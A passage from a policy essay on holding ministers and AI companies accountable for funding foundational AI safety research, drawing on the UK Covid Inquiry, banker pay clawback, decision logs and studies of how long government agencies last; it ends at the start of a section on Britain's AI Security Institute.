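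Auditors can then check the labels by sampling. Suppose a company reports that 20% of its compute went to safety research. The auditors draw 200 jobs at random from those labeled safety research, giving larger jobs a proportionally higher chance of selection, and find that 60 are mislabeled. The corrected share is 20% × 140/200 = 14%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 15%. The watchdog would publish the 14% beside the company's 20%. Evaluators with employee-like access could do this work, since they can read project documents and question staff. The office that the RAISE Act creates in New York's financial regulator, which already supervises banks, would be a natural employer for them in the United States.

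Sampling would not catch a company that ran genuine but pointless safety experiments on thousands of chips to raise its percentage. Publishing staff numbers helps a little, because wasting people's time is harder to hide than wasting chips. Compute is also a poor measure of some foundational research. A group working on the theory of learning may need a few good mathematicians and almost no chips, so a company could close the group without changing its compute percentage, though Clause 5 would force it to announce the closure.

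## Consequences for people who have already left office

A quarterly disclosure can embarrass an AI executive who is still in the job, and a watchdog can embarrass a minister, but neither has much effect on somebody who left before the harm appeared. After people leave, an inquiry can still criticise them, an employer can withhold pay they have already earned, and a regulator can fine them. Governments could also reward people years later for decisions that turned out well.

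The hypothetical minister who cancelled a research programme on hidden faults in year 0 is a useful test case for each accountability tool. The minister left office in year 2, engineers needed the method the programme was meant to develop in year 8, and an inquiry reported in year 12.

### An inquiry that mostly blamed structures

Britain set up the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in June 2022 under a retired judge, Heather Hallett. She can compel witnesses to testify, but the Inquiries Act 2005 forbids her to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Her first report, in July 2024, covered the country's preparedness between 2009 and early 2020. All four prime ministers from that period had left office by the time she published it.

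Hallett found that Britain, which had ranked second in the world in a 2019 readiness index, had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned only for influenza, the planning structures were too complex, and the risk assessments were significantly flawed, according to Serjeants' Inn's *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024). There were more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid by the end of 2023. Hallett thought better processes might have avoided some of that loss, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

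The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry mostly criticized structures, mainly the "lead government department" model, in which one ministry prepares for each kind of emergency. In her *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), she explained that a single ministry had little ability to oversee the rest of government's work.

She did blame the health secretaries who kept the outdated 2011 influenza strategy, their advisers and the devolved governments for failing to have its flaws examined, and she named Matt Hancock among them. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, had been chancellor until two weeks before the report came out. Neither man faced a formal penalty, because an inquiry cannot impose one.

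Blaming structures was reasonable in this case because nobody had decided to leave the country unprepared. Dozens of people had left a bad plan unchanged over ten years, and research deficits often build up the same way. The invented minister is easier to blame because cancelling the programme was one person's decision.

### What the government did with the recommendations

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists Hallett's ten recommendations, one of which concerned a research deficit. She wanted the government to commission "hibernated" studies, designed in advance and ready to start when a new disease appears, to find out how far a virus has spread and which public health measures work. She could be this specific because the pandemic had shown what ministers needed to know. An inquiry into foundational AI safety research might struggle to identify which result had been missing, even after the harm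 occurred.

Another recommendation was that each government should report to its legislature at least every three years. The report would list the advice the government had received on reducing each risk, whether it had accepted that advice, and the costs and benefits of living with the risk instead. A similar rule for AI safety would make a minister estimate the cost of a research cut before anyone knew the consequences.

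In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) replied that it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations. It had already created a single Cabinet committee for resilience. But it kept the lead department model, even for catastrophic risks, while giving the Cabinet Office a larger role. It also avoided creating an independent statutory body to assess preparedness, which Hallett had called her most important recommendation (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). Labour ministers could easily accept that earlier, mostly Conservative, governments had failed, but they were less willing to create a body that would judge their own work.

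In its July 2025 update, the UK Government marked the recommendation on reports to legislatures as closed. Since November 2025 it has published a dashboard of its progress, which it redesigned in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). Campaigners are less satisfied. In September 2026, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK rated the government's response to the 36 recommendations in the inquiry's first three reports. It judged 11 to be on track, 13 to be making moderate progress, six to be making little progress and six to have been rejected (*Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*).

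British governments have a poor record of acting on inquiries into healthcare scandals. These inquiries have made more than 1,400 recommendations over three decades, and researchers found evidence that governments had implemented about 300, according to Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*. Some of the others may have led to changes the researchers could not trace.

An inquiry into the hypothetical minister's cut would probably produce an accurate account and a paragraph of criticism, then send its recommendations to a government that had no part in the decision. Politicians who care about their reputations may want to avoid hostile questions under oath. But for that to affect the decision, a minister in year 0 would have to take seriously the prospect of being questioned in year 12, when most political careers are over.

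### Pay that banks hold back

British banking rules let banks cut or take back bankers' pay years after a decision. Regulators introduced them after the 2008 financial crisis, when bankers had collected bonuses on deals that later lost huge sums. A bank must defer part of a large bonus, paying it in stages over several years, and can reduce the unpaid part if a decision turns out badly in the meantime. It can also use clawback, which means taking back pay the banker has already received, if a past decision proves harmful. Clawback must remain possible for at least seven years after the award, and for up to ten if a senior manager is under investigation.

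The regulators relaxed the deferral rules in October 2025 (Prudential Regulation Authority, *PS21/25*, 2025). The retention period in the table is the extra time bankers had to wait before selling shares they had received (Bank of England, *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*).

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral for senior managers | Up to 7 years | 4 years |
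| When staged payments begin | From year 3 for some senior managers | From the time of the award |
| Retention period for deferred shares | 6 to 12 months | None |
| Amount deferred from a £1m bonus | £600,000 | £468,000 |

The last row reflects a change in the deferral rate. Banks used to defer 60% of the whole bonus once it passed £500,000. On a £1 million bonus, they now defer 40% of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000).

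The regulators had proposed a five-year deferral period for senior managers, but some banks and other respondents wanted a shorter one. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepted four years, partly because of its analysis of how long bad decisions take to come to light. In that analysis, 70% of adverse outcomes had emerged within four years, compared with less than half within three. The regulators accept that more problems may now emerge after the deferral period. They rely on clawback and on an expectation that banks will freeze payments to anyone under investigation.

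These periods are too short for a research decision. Under the old rules, the hypothetical minister would have received the last payment at about the time engineers first needed the missing method. Under the new rules, that payment would have come four years earlier, and ordinary clawback would have expired in year 7.

The evidence that such rules change behaviour is limited. In a 2018 laboratory experiment by Bank of England researchers and a colleague, people took fewer risks when they could lose a bonus, but the effect weakened when the bonus depended on a demanding target. Lilian Chan and colleagues reported in 2015 that American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawback for misstated accounts corrected their accounts less often afterwards, but their managers found other ways to meet profit targets, including cutting research and development. Clawback rules meant to protect research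 would need to guard against such cuts.

### Why £50,000 would not deter a minister

Ministers do not receive bonuses, but a law could hold back part of their salaries. Suppose it held back £50,000 for eight years. That is about three-quarters of what a British cabinet minister earns in a year on top of an MP's salary. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that harm appears in that time, and a 20% chance that an investigator then attributes it to the minister's decision. The expected loss is:

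£50,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 = £3,000

This works out at £375 for each year of waiting, which is unlikely to change the decision of a minister who needs to find £20 million of savings by March.

| Change to the example | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | £3,000 |
| Money held for four years, when half the harm has appeared | £1,500 |
| Better records double the chance of attribution | £6,000 |
| A company executive with £5m held back | £300,000 |

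The law would have to withhold about £833,000 to give the minister an expected loss of £50,000, and few people could afford the job on those terms. Criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher penalty does, so improving records is more promising than withholding more money.

Deferred pay makes more sense at AI companies than in government, because their executives hold shares worth many times a minister's salary. Companies also know how to write the contracts, as OpenAI's exit paperwork showed. A contract could let the company take back shares from an executive who signed a false report on safety research.

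### Fining a named manager

After the bank HBOS collapsed in 2008, regulators fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings. It was hard to prove who had been responsible for what. Since 2016, every senior banker in Britain has had a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can fine a senior manager if something goes wrong in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

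The bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts for weeks. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. In April 2023, after he had left the bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620. Since 2016 senior bankers have also faced up to seven years in prison for recklessly causing a bank to fail, but no banker has gone to prison under that law.

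The TSB case was much easier to pursue than a research cut would be, because the system failed as soon as the bank switched it on. But Abarca's duty is a useful model, because the regulator had to show that he had not taken reasonable steps, not that a more careful manager would have prevented every problem.

A similar duty for a research minister would avoid the hardest question in the invented case, whether the cancelled programme would have succeeded. The minister would have to read the officials' advice, obtain an estimate of the consequences and record the reasons for the decision. An investigator could check all of this without knowing what the research would have found. This answers the objection about uncertain causation well, but a minister who followed every step and then made a foolish decision would face no penalty.

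### A signed decision log

All of these tools need a record from the time of the decision. One way to create it is a decision log, which the minister or executive signs whenever they start, cancel or substantially change a research programme. For the invented case, the entry might read:

- **Decision:** End the programme on hidden faults on 31 March, saving £20 million over four years.
- **Advice received:** Officials recommended continuing. Two of the five outside reviewers favoured closing it.
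- **Option rejected:** Keep the two strongest research groups for £10 million.
- **Forecast relied on:** There is a 70% chance that AI companies will publish an equally good method within five years.
- **Signed:** The research minister, for this decision, and the finance minister, for the budget that made it necessary.

An investigator in year 12 could use the log to compare the minister's forecasts with events, as the watchdog would do with officials' estimates. Without the log, the minister could claim at that point to have relied on whichever forecast looked best.

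Ministers might write bland log entries or invent respectable reasons. To make this harder, officials should send their advice directly to the watchdog on the day they give it, so that nobody can revise it later. The log should also cover decisions to continue programmes. Otherwise ministers would avoid paperwork by not cancelling programmes, and failed research would keep receiving money.

Ordinary record-keeping is less reliable than this. Boris Johnson, for example, could not give the Covid-19 Inquiry about 5,000 of his WhatsApp messages from the first half of 2020.

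Britain already has something close to a decision log for spending. A department's top official who thinks a payment is poor value can ask the minister for a written order, called a direction, which the department normally publishes. In June 2015 the Cabinet Office's top official advised against a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company, but two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matt Hancock, ordered it in writing. The charity closed within days of receiving the money. Everyone could see who had approved the grant, but Hancock became health secretary three years later.

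A good record can show who was responsible without anyone having to impose a consequence. Ministerial directions also rarely cover cuts, because officials usually ask for them when a minister wants to spend money.

### Judging without hindsight

A log helps investigators see what the minister knew, but they will still know what happened next. In a 1995 study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24% thought it was necessary. Among others who saw the same evidence but also learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Warning people about hindsight did not help.

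An investigator with the log of a cancelled programme would probably make the same mistake. One remedy is to have a panel judge the decision before anyone knows the outcome. The panel could review each log three years after the decision, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and say whether it thought the minister had been reasonable. An inquiry in year 12 could then start from the panel's opinion.

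An early review answers most of the hindsight objection. The panel would still know some things the minister did not, since AI changes quickly, but it would not know about the disaster. The review would also take place while more of the people involved are still in public life. However, a review held before any harm has occurred attracts little attention, so a harsh opinion might not matter much.

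### Paying researchers after they succeed

Accountability usually means penalties, but it can also include retroactive prizes, which pay for work after it has proved useful. The argument for them is that people agree more easily on what has helped than on what will help. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, has used this approach to fund software that its users share. In a round that ended in January 2024, it divided 30 million of its own tokens among 501 projects.

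A government could promise to award £50 million in ten years' time for the foundational AI safety research that turns out to matter most. A panel could then ask the engineers who build safety tools which earlier results they depend on, and divide the money accordingly. The panel would not need to work out what a cancelled programme might have achieved. But a prize can only reward work that somebody did, so it would not penalise a minister who prevented research.

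Researchers also need income before the prize is paid in year 10. Investors could fund them in exchange for a share of the prize, but only if they trusted a government ten years from now to pay it. A prize also rewards success without penalizing harm, so a team might publish a risky method that could either win the prize or help an attacker. The panel should therefore be able to refuse payment for work that was reckless when the team did it.

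### Pensions that depend on the future

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill apply late rewards to politics. They also propose government research institutes to study long-term trends, and permanent assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to advise on the distant future. Bills with significant long-term effects would come with a "posterity impact statement" estimating those effects.

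A statement could carry a financial penalty. John and MacAskill suggest that legislators could be required to pay an insurance premium covering the damage they expect a bill to cause, with a reduction for expected benefits. This would fit AI safety research poorly because cancelling a programme usually requires no bill, and nobody can yet estimate the damage well enough to set a premium.

John and MacAskill's most ambitious idea is a second legislative chamber devoted to future generations. Under what they call "backwards pensioning", its members' pensions would depend on how well the chamber's decisions had worked out some decades later. Either agreed measures of performance or the members of the later chamber would determine the amount. John and MacAskill admit that the whole proposal is speculative.

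In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John proposes an advisory assembly of randomly chosen citizens who would serve for three to five years. About 30 years later, another assembly would judge their work and set their bonuses. A third assembly would judge the second 30 years after that, partly on whether it had judged fairly. Archivists would record every decision and discussion for later assemblies to evaluate.

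The scheme works only if the judges care more about their own future bonuses than about being generous to their predecessors. In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann expresses this as:

γ < 1 − δ

Here γ is the value the judges get from giving £1 to their predecessors, and δ is the share of a future bonus's value that they discount for impatience and the risk that they die first or somebody abolishes the scheme. If the condition fails, the judges will hand out undeserved bonuses, and stopping them would take ever larger rewards.

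Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a government abolishes the scheme, people discount the future by 3% a year, and a quarter of them die within 30 years. A promise of £1 in 30 years is then worth 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.75, or about 12p. The scheme fails if the judges value giving away £1 at more than 12p. With an eight-year wait and a 5% chance of death, the promise is worth about 59p. The scheme is therefore more workable for AI safety research, where the lag is shorter.

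A more lasting problem is that the scheme could settle into any of several stable patterns. In one, each assembly expects the next to reward everybody, so it has no reason to be strict. John thinks the assembly's mandate and the threat of abolition would discourage this, but concedes that nobody has ever tried such a scheme. The Israeli and Hungarian bodies were short-lived, so few people would put much trust in a 30-year promise. John suggests that if a government closes the assembly, a temporary panel should still judge and pay its members. Putting the money in a trust at the start would make that promise more believable.

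Young politicians may need such an incentive too, even though they will live with the consequences. John reports in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* that researchers have found no relationship between age and support for long-term policies.

### Paying now for a later verdict

Paying people according to forecasts of a later judgment would solve part of the timing problem, though John and MacAskill do not suggest it. Suppose a panel will score a minister's decision from 0 to 100 in year 10. In year 1, independent forecasters predict a score of 30, and the minister receives 30% of a £20,000 bonus, or £6,000. The forecasters are paid in year 10, based on how close their predictions were to the panel's score.

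The minister would feel the effect while still in office and could raise the bonus by restoring the programme. To save money, the panel could score only a random tenth of all decisions, as long as nobody knew in advance which ones. But the forecasters would try to predict the panel's opinion, including any hindsight or political bias, and they would have little past experience to draw on because no such panel exists. The scheme would be worth trying on a small scale with officials at a research agency, where a mistake would cost only part of a bonus.

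### Shared decisions and reluctant candidates

Governments make most funding decisions collectively, so it is hard to hold one person responsible. British ministers must publicly support even decisions they opposed in private.

Banks face the same problem. Since October 2025 the regulators have required them to consider reducing pay up the management chain after a bad outcome. Some respondents asked what to do when the link between a manager and the outcome was unclear, for example because markets had moved. The Prudential Regulation Authority declined to give more guidance and left the decision to each bank. A government could do better by assigning responsibility beforehand. The finance minister would sign for the total funding and the research minister for how it is divided, so each would answer for a separate choice. This works well for a single cut, but it covers ten years of inaction,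 as in the Covid case, only if the law also requires each new minister to sign a statement accepting or changing the existing plan.

The objection that such rules would deter capable people is harder to answer. The regulators shortened the deferral of bankers' bonuses partly to help British banks compete for staff, and it is hard to measure how many good people the old rules had put off. Bankers receive large bonuses in return for the risk. A minister would face years of uncertainty on a modest salary, and a scientist running a research agency could return to a university instead. Cautious people might leave first, since they would worry most about a future investigation.

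Penalties for bad outcomes would discourage more people from taking office, because nobody can guarantee the results of research. A penalty only for failing to keep the log, hiding advice or signing a false statement would put off far fewer people, since an honest minister could avoid it. Such misconduct would also be easier to prove in year 12. A government probably cannot fairly go further than publishing the early review's opinion on the quality of the decision itself.

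## Protecting the institution from closure and budget cuts

An inquiry in year 12 can read a minister's decision log only if the watchdog that holds it has outlasted several governments, including some that disliked what it published. Political scientists have measured how long public bodies last, and many close sooner than people expect.

### How long American agencies last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested the belief that government agencies never die. He used the *United States Government Manual*, which lists current agencies and has an appendix of closed ones, to find every qualifying US government agency created between 1946 and 1997. He counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone, or a move to another department with the agency intact, did not count.

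Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but it is 59%, as Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but he looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that were created and ended between those years.

Politics explained many of the closures. An agency's risk of termination in any year was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency when the agency began and the other party now controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive decision. Having a separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference.

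Lewis returned to the data two years later to see which designs lasted. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, models the lifetime T of an agency in years as:

ln T = 2.26 + the coefficients of its features + a random term with a standard deviation of 1.39

An agency with none of the features has a typical (median) lifetime of e^2.26, or about 9.6 years. Each feature multiplies that figure.

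| Feature | Coefficient | Multiplies the typical lifetime by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Budget request bypasses normal White House review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Limit on appointees from any one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Fixed terms for appointees | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| Regulates an industry | 0.94 | 2.6 |

The effect of fixed terms is the least certain of these. Fixed terms alone would not offset the shorter life of a commission (0.43 − 0.69 = −0.26), but fixed terms and party balance together would.

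The two dates that matter in the invented case are year 8 and year 12. Under the model, an agency created by statute has a 58% chance of lasting 12 years, which is the chance that the random term exceeds ln 12 − 2.75.

| Design | Still open in year 8 | Still open in year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Created by executive decision | 55% | 44% |
| Created by statute | 69% | 58% |
| Statutory commission with fixed terms and party balance | 87% | 80% |

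These percentages are rough. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and research institutions, which are the most similar to a safety watchdog or laboratory. Congress may also give the strongest protection to the agencies it already cares most about, which might have lasted anyway.

Britain differs in some respects. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) studied British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, and found that a change of governing party did not affect their risk of closure. Regulators set up to make a government's promises credible lasted longer than other bodies. Heavy public debt made closures more likely, especially under left-wing governments. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, by Lewis and Daniel Carpenter, reports that tight budgets had the opposite effect in the United States. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, so politicians avoid it when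 the deficit is high. They also found that the risk of closure does not simply fall as an agency gets older.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give legislators their own advice on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on the board that oversaw it. By the 1990s it had a budget of about $22 million a year and roughly 200 staff, including temporary staff. It had published about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

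Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that the Office of Technology Assessment's reports took too long and overlapped with other bodies' work. Some Republicans still resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Amory Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save the office, but Congress ended its funding and it closed in September 1995.

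The office was created by statute and its budget did not go through normal White House review, two features that Lewis associates with long life. His model would give it a typical lifetime of 64 years and only about a one in four chance of ending within 23. But those features protect against presidents, and it was Congress that closed the office, by leaving it out of one annual spending bill without repealing the law that created it.

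The effects of closing the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 are hard to trace, because Congress could still ask its research service and the National Academies for advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began producing a few technology assessments in 2002, but it did not set up a dedicated science and technology team comparable to the old office until 2019, 24 years after the closure.

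### The Sustainable Development Commission

Britain's Sustainable Development Commission advised ministers on combining economic growth with environmental protection, and assessed how well departments met their own targets. The Labour government set it up in 2000 without an Act of Parliament. In July 2010, two months after a Conservative-led coalition took office, the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that she would end its funding. It closed in March 2011.

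The coalition was cutting both spending and the number of public bodies, but closing the commission saved only a few million pounds a year. The commission argued that its advice on energy, water and waste had saved departments many times what it cost to run. Spelman justified the closure by saying that her own department should lead on the subject instead of delegating it to an outside body.

After the closure, the government reported on its own departments' performance. The Environmental Audit Committee, a committee of MPs, took on more of the scrutiny with a much smaller staff. The Welsh government appointed Peter Davies, who had been the commission's member for Wales, as its own commissioner, a forerunner of the statutory post.

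In the same year, under the same government, the Climate Change Committee, which the 2008 Act had created, survived the review of public bodies. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which was set up in 1970 without an Act, closed alongside the Sustainable Development Commission despite its 41 years of work. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit Lewis's finding about statutes.

### The US AI Safety Institute

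The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2023, after an executive order by President Biden. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on voluntary agreements with companies and on threats to national security.

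In 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports.

CAISI, the US centre for AI safety, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and several staff have left, according to an Associated Press investigation (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The report gives no headcount, but if each employee costs $250,000 a year in total, $10 million would pay for 40 people and nothing else. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind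 Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance, and in late 2026 NIST was inviting comments, until 22 February 2027, on the centre's draft methods for measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems, a role far removed from foundational research.

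Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

Congress may write the centre into law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so, with up to $20 million a year until 2032 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year, as it did for the Office of Technology Assessment until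 1995.

Under Lewis's rules the AI Safety Institute would probably count as surviving, because it has stayed in NIST even though its name and much of its work have changed. His 59% figure therefore understates how often a body stops doing what its founders wanted. Lewis notes that the share would be higher if he had counted agencies whose missions had changed fundamentally.

### Signs of decline

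A body usually weakens before it closes or changes purpose, and outsiders can see some of the signs:

- **Unfilled posts.** CAISSI had been without a permanent director for more than three months by November 2026. An acting head who also runs the parent agency has little time to fight for the smaller body's budget.
- **Late appointments.** Israel's commission for future generations ended because the Knesset never chose a second commissioner.
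- **A narrower mandate.** In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's own office. An official has since said that the administration's priorities sway the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*).
- **Money moved to urgent work.** Suppose a safety institute has 100 staff, 30 of them on foundational research, and each new generation of models takes five of the 30 for testing. After six generations nobody is left on foundational research, though the budget and the headcount are the same.
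- **Fewer publications.** This is often the easiest sign to spot, but a drop in one kind of report can hide behind a rise in another, as CAISSI's draft guidance shows.

Healthy agencies have vacancies too, so none of these signs proves decline. They are more useful with limits set in advance. A law could require the minister to explain why any senior post has been empty for six months, and the watchdog could publish an annual count of the people doing foundational research.

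### What the protections are worth

Constitutional status may help an institution survive a change of government, but it doesn't guarantee that the institution will keep its powers. Westall (2017), in *An Opportunity for Transformational Change*, argues that an institution standing alone is easy to remove when parties change, and notes that the Hungarian and Welsh bodies both rested on constitutional texts. The Hungarian commissioner still lost powers after a new government replaced the constitution, though the constitutional text may have helped a weaker version of the office survive. Westall thinks the office also survived because caring for descendants suited a nationalist government's idea of the nation. The American centre may have benefited similarly when it dropped the word "safety" and took up national security.

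A fixed legal term can protect an institution until the term expires, but the institution may then close. ARIA cannot be closed by regulation during its ten-year term, whereas Israel's commission lapsed when its mandate ended. The law creating a watchdog should let its head stay in office until a successor arrives, so that opponents gain nothing by waiting for the head's term to end.

Lewis's results support funding and appointments that bypass the executive, and some parliamentary watchdogs have lasted well. New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, whom parliament chooses, has operated since 1987. Britain's National Audit Office gets its budget through a commission of MPs, and its head serves a single ten-year term. Canada put its environment commissioner inside the auditor general's office, so a government that wanted to close the post would have to confront the auditor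 general. These examples are weak evidence, though, because a search for long-lived watchdogs finds only the ones that survived. The US Office of Technology Assessment also had a budget from the legislature and a bipartisan board, and Congress defunded it in 1995. Parliamentary control protects a watchdog from ministers but leaves it exposed to a new majority, and in Britain the majority usually does what ministers want.

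Having several funders helps only if none of them is too large. Suppose a body can survive on half its income, and each funder has an independent 30% chance of leaving within ten years. With one funder, the risk of closure is 30%. With four equal funders, at least three must leave, and the risk is:

4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.084, or 8.4%

If one of the four funders provides 70% of the money, the risk goes back up to 30%. The Sustainable Development Commission belonged jointly to the British government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the British government provided most of its funding, and the devolved governments did not keep it open without that support. Funders also tend to leave at the same time, for example in a recession, so the benefit of having several funders is smaller than calculated.

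The best evidence for the value of a constituency is the public response to two of Spelman's plans in 2011. In January she proposed to sell or lease much of England's public forest, and she abandoned the plan in February after more than half a million people signed a petition against it. The Sustainable Development Commission closed six weeks later with little public protest.

Few members of the public would campaign to save an AI safety watchdog. Its most likely defenders are researchers, who have an obvious financial interest, and AI companies. OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the American centre more funding and support. Companies will probably defend a government office that tests their models quietly and gives customers confidence in them, but they have much less reason to defend one that publishes how little they spend on safety research.

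### The case against entrenchment

Entrenchment legally protects a body or budget so that abolishing it takes more than an ordinary vote. The objection is that a law is legitimate partly because the people living under it can change it, and that today's majority has no better claim to rule than the majority ten years from now. If today's legislators require a two-thirds vote to close a watchdog, they give themselves more say over the future than the people who will live in it. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that no generation could bind the next, and that every law should lapse after 19 years.

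The objection is especially awkward for supporters of safety research, because they want to protect people in the future and entrenchment would restrict those people's choices.

Entrenchment can also preserve mistakes. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that institutions for governing AI are hard to change and that early choices constrain later ones. The risk is greater because experts disagree widely about how AI will progress. A 2021 law that protected the research popular at the time might now be funding methods that nobody uses. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed direction within two years of starting.

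Lewis adds that because insulated agencies live longer, they make up a growing share of those that remain, even if governments never change how they create new ones. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies by executive decision and 100 statutory commissions with fixed terms and party balance. By his model, about 21 of the first kind and 57 of the second would still exist after 30 years. Insulated agencies would then make up nearly three-quarters of the total, up from half. The problem is that each new president would control less of the government than the last.

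Lewis's explanation also weakens the objection somewhat. He thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to what Congress wants, though he assumes this and does not measure it. If he is right, the agencies escape the president's control but still answer to elected legislators. A watchdog that reports to parliament can likewise remain under democratic control even if the minister it monitors cannot dismiss its head.

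### Replies to the objection

The objection is weaker in Britain, because Parliament cannot reliably bind its successors. A 2011 law required two-thirds of MPs to agree before an early election. When Boris Johnson could not get two-thirds in October 2019, Parliament passed a short Act by a simple majority and held the election. The Conservatives would likewise need only a simple majority to keep their promise to repeal the Climate Change Act. But if a simple majority can remove an institution's protection, entrenchment loses most of its purpose.

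Supporters can also reply that neglect constrains future majorities too. If a majority cancels ten years of foundational research, its successors cannot vote to recover those years, whereas if it funds the research, they remain free to stop. Even a quick reversal is expensive. After the US Education Department hurriedly shrank its research institute, it had to rehire researchers and restore contracts. Newhouse (2026), in *Rehired researchers, restored contracts*, puts the cost to taxpayers in the millions. This is a good argument for making closure slow, but it does not show that any particular programme deserves protection, since every interest group can claim that its own project would be hard to restart.

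Sunset reviews, which close a body on a set date unless the legislature renews it, address the worry about mistakes more directly. Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977 and has abolished or merged more than 80 of them. Other American states tried sunset reviews and dropped them, partly because they took a lot of legislators' time. The weakness for a watchdog is that closure becomes the default. A hostile majority can let it close without defending the decision or even making one, as the Israeli case shows. The review is worth keeping if the watchdog continues unless legislators vote to end it. The review should also fall well after an election, since Lewis found the danger greatest in the first year after one party replaces the other in full control.

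The mildest alternative is a duty to explain, under which the government may close the watchdog or cut its budget but must publish its reasons. This is hard to object to on democratic grounds, but explanations have a poor record of preventing cuts and closures. British ministers explained their cut to overseas aid and made it anyway, and Spelman gave her reasons for closing the commission.

Canada has a stronger version, in which a legislature can override certain constitutional rights by declaring the override in the law. The override lapses after five years unless the legislature passes it again. In November 2022 Ontario used this power to impose a contract on school workers, then repealed the law within two weeks after a strike and threats of wider action. Quebec renewed the override in its law on religious symbols when the five years ran out in 2024. A determined majority can therefore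 keep an override in force, but it has to declare it publicly each time, and the next majority can decide whether to renew it.

A government could suspend a watchdog or its minimum budget by passing a law that named the suspension and gave the reasons. The protection would return after three years unless Parliament voted to suspend it again, so inaction would favour the watchdog. This meets the democratic objection better than a two-thirds rule, because an ordinary majority could always suspend the protection. But staff would leave during three years without funding, so the watchdog might have nobody left when its protection returned.

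That risk is a reason to protect the watchdog's duties separately from the watchdog. Lewis found that when American agencies end, their functions usually pass to another agency. The law could name the national auditor as successor in advance, to take over the watchdog's records, its right to data and its annual report on research spending if the watchdog closes. The auditor would know less about AI, but the decision logs would still exist in year 12.

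## A worked design for a national AI safety research commitment

Britain is a good case for putting these tools together. It already has a public body that does AI safety research, the AI Security Institute, which ministers could close without asking Parliament.

### How the AI Security Institute grew

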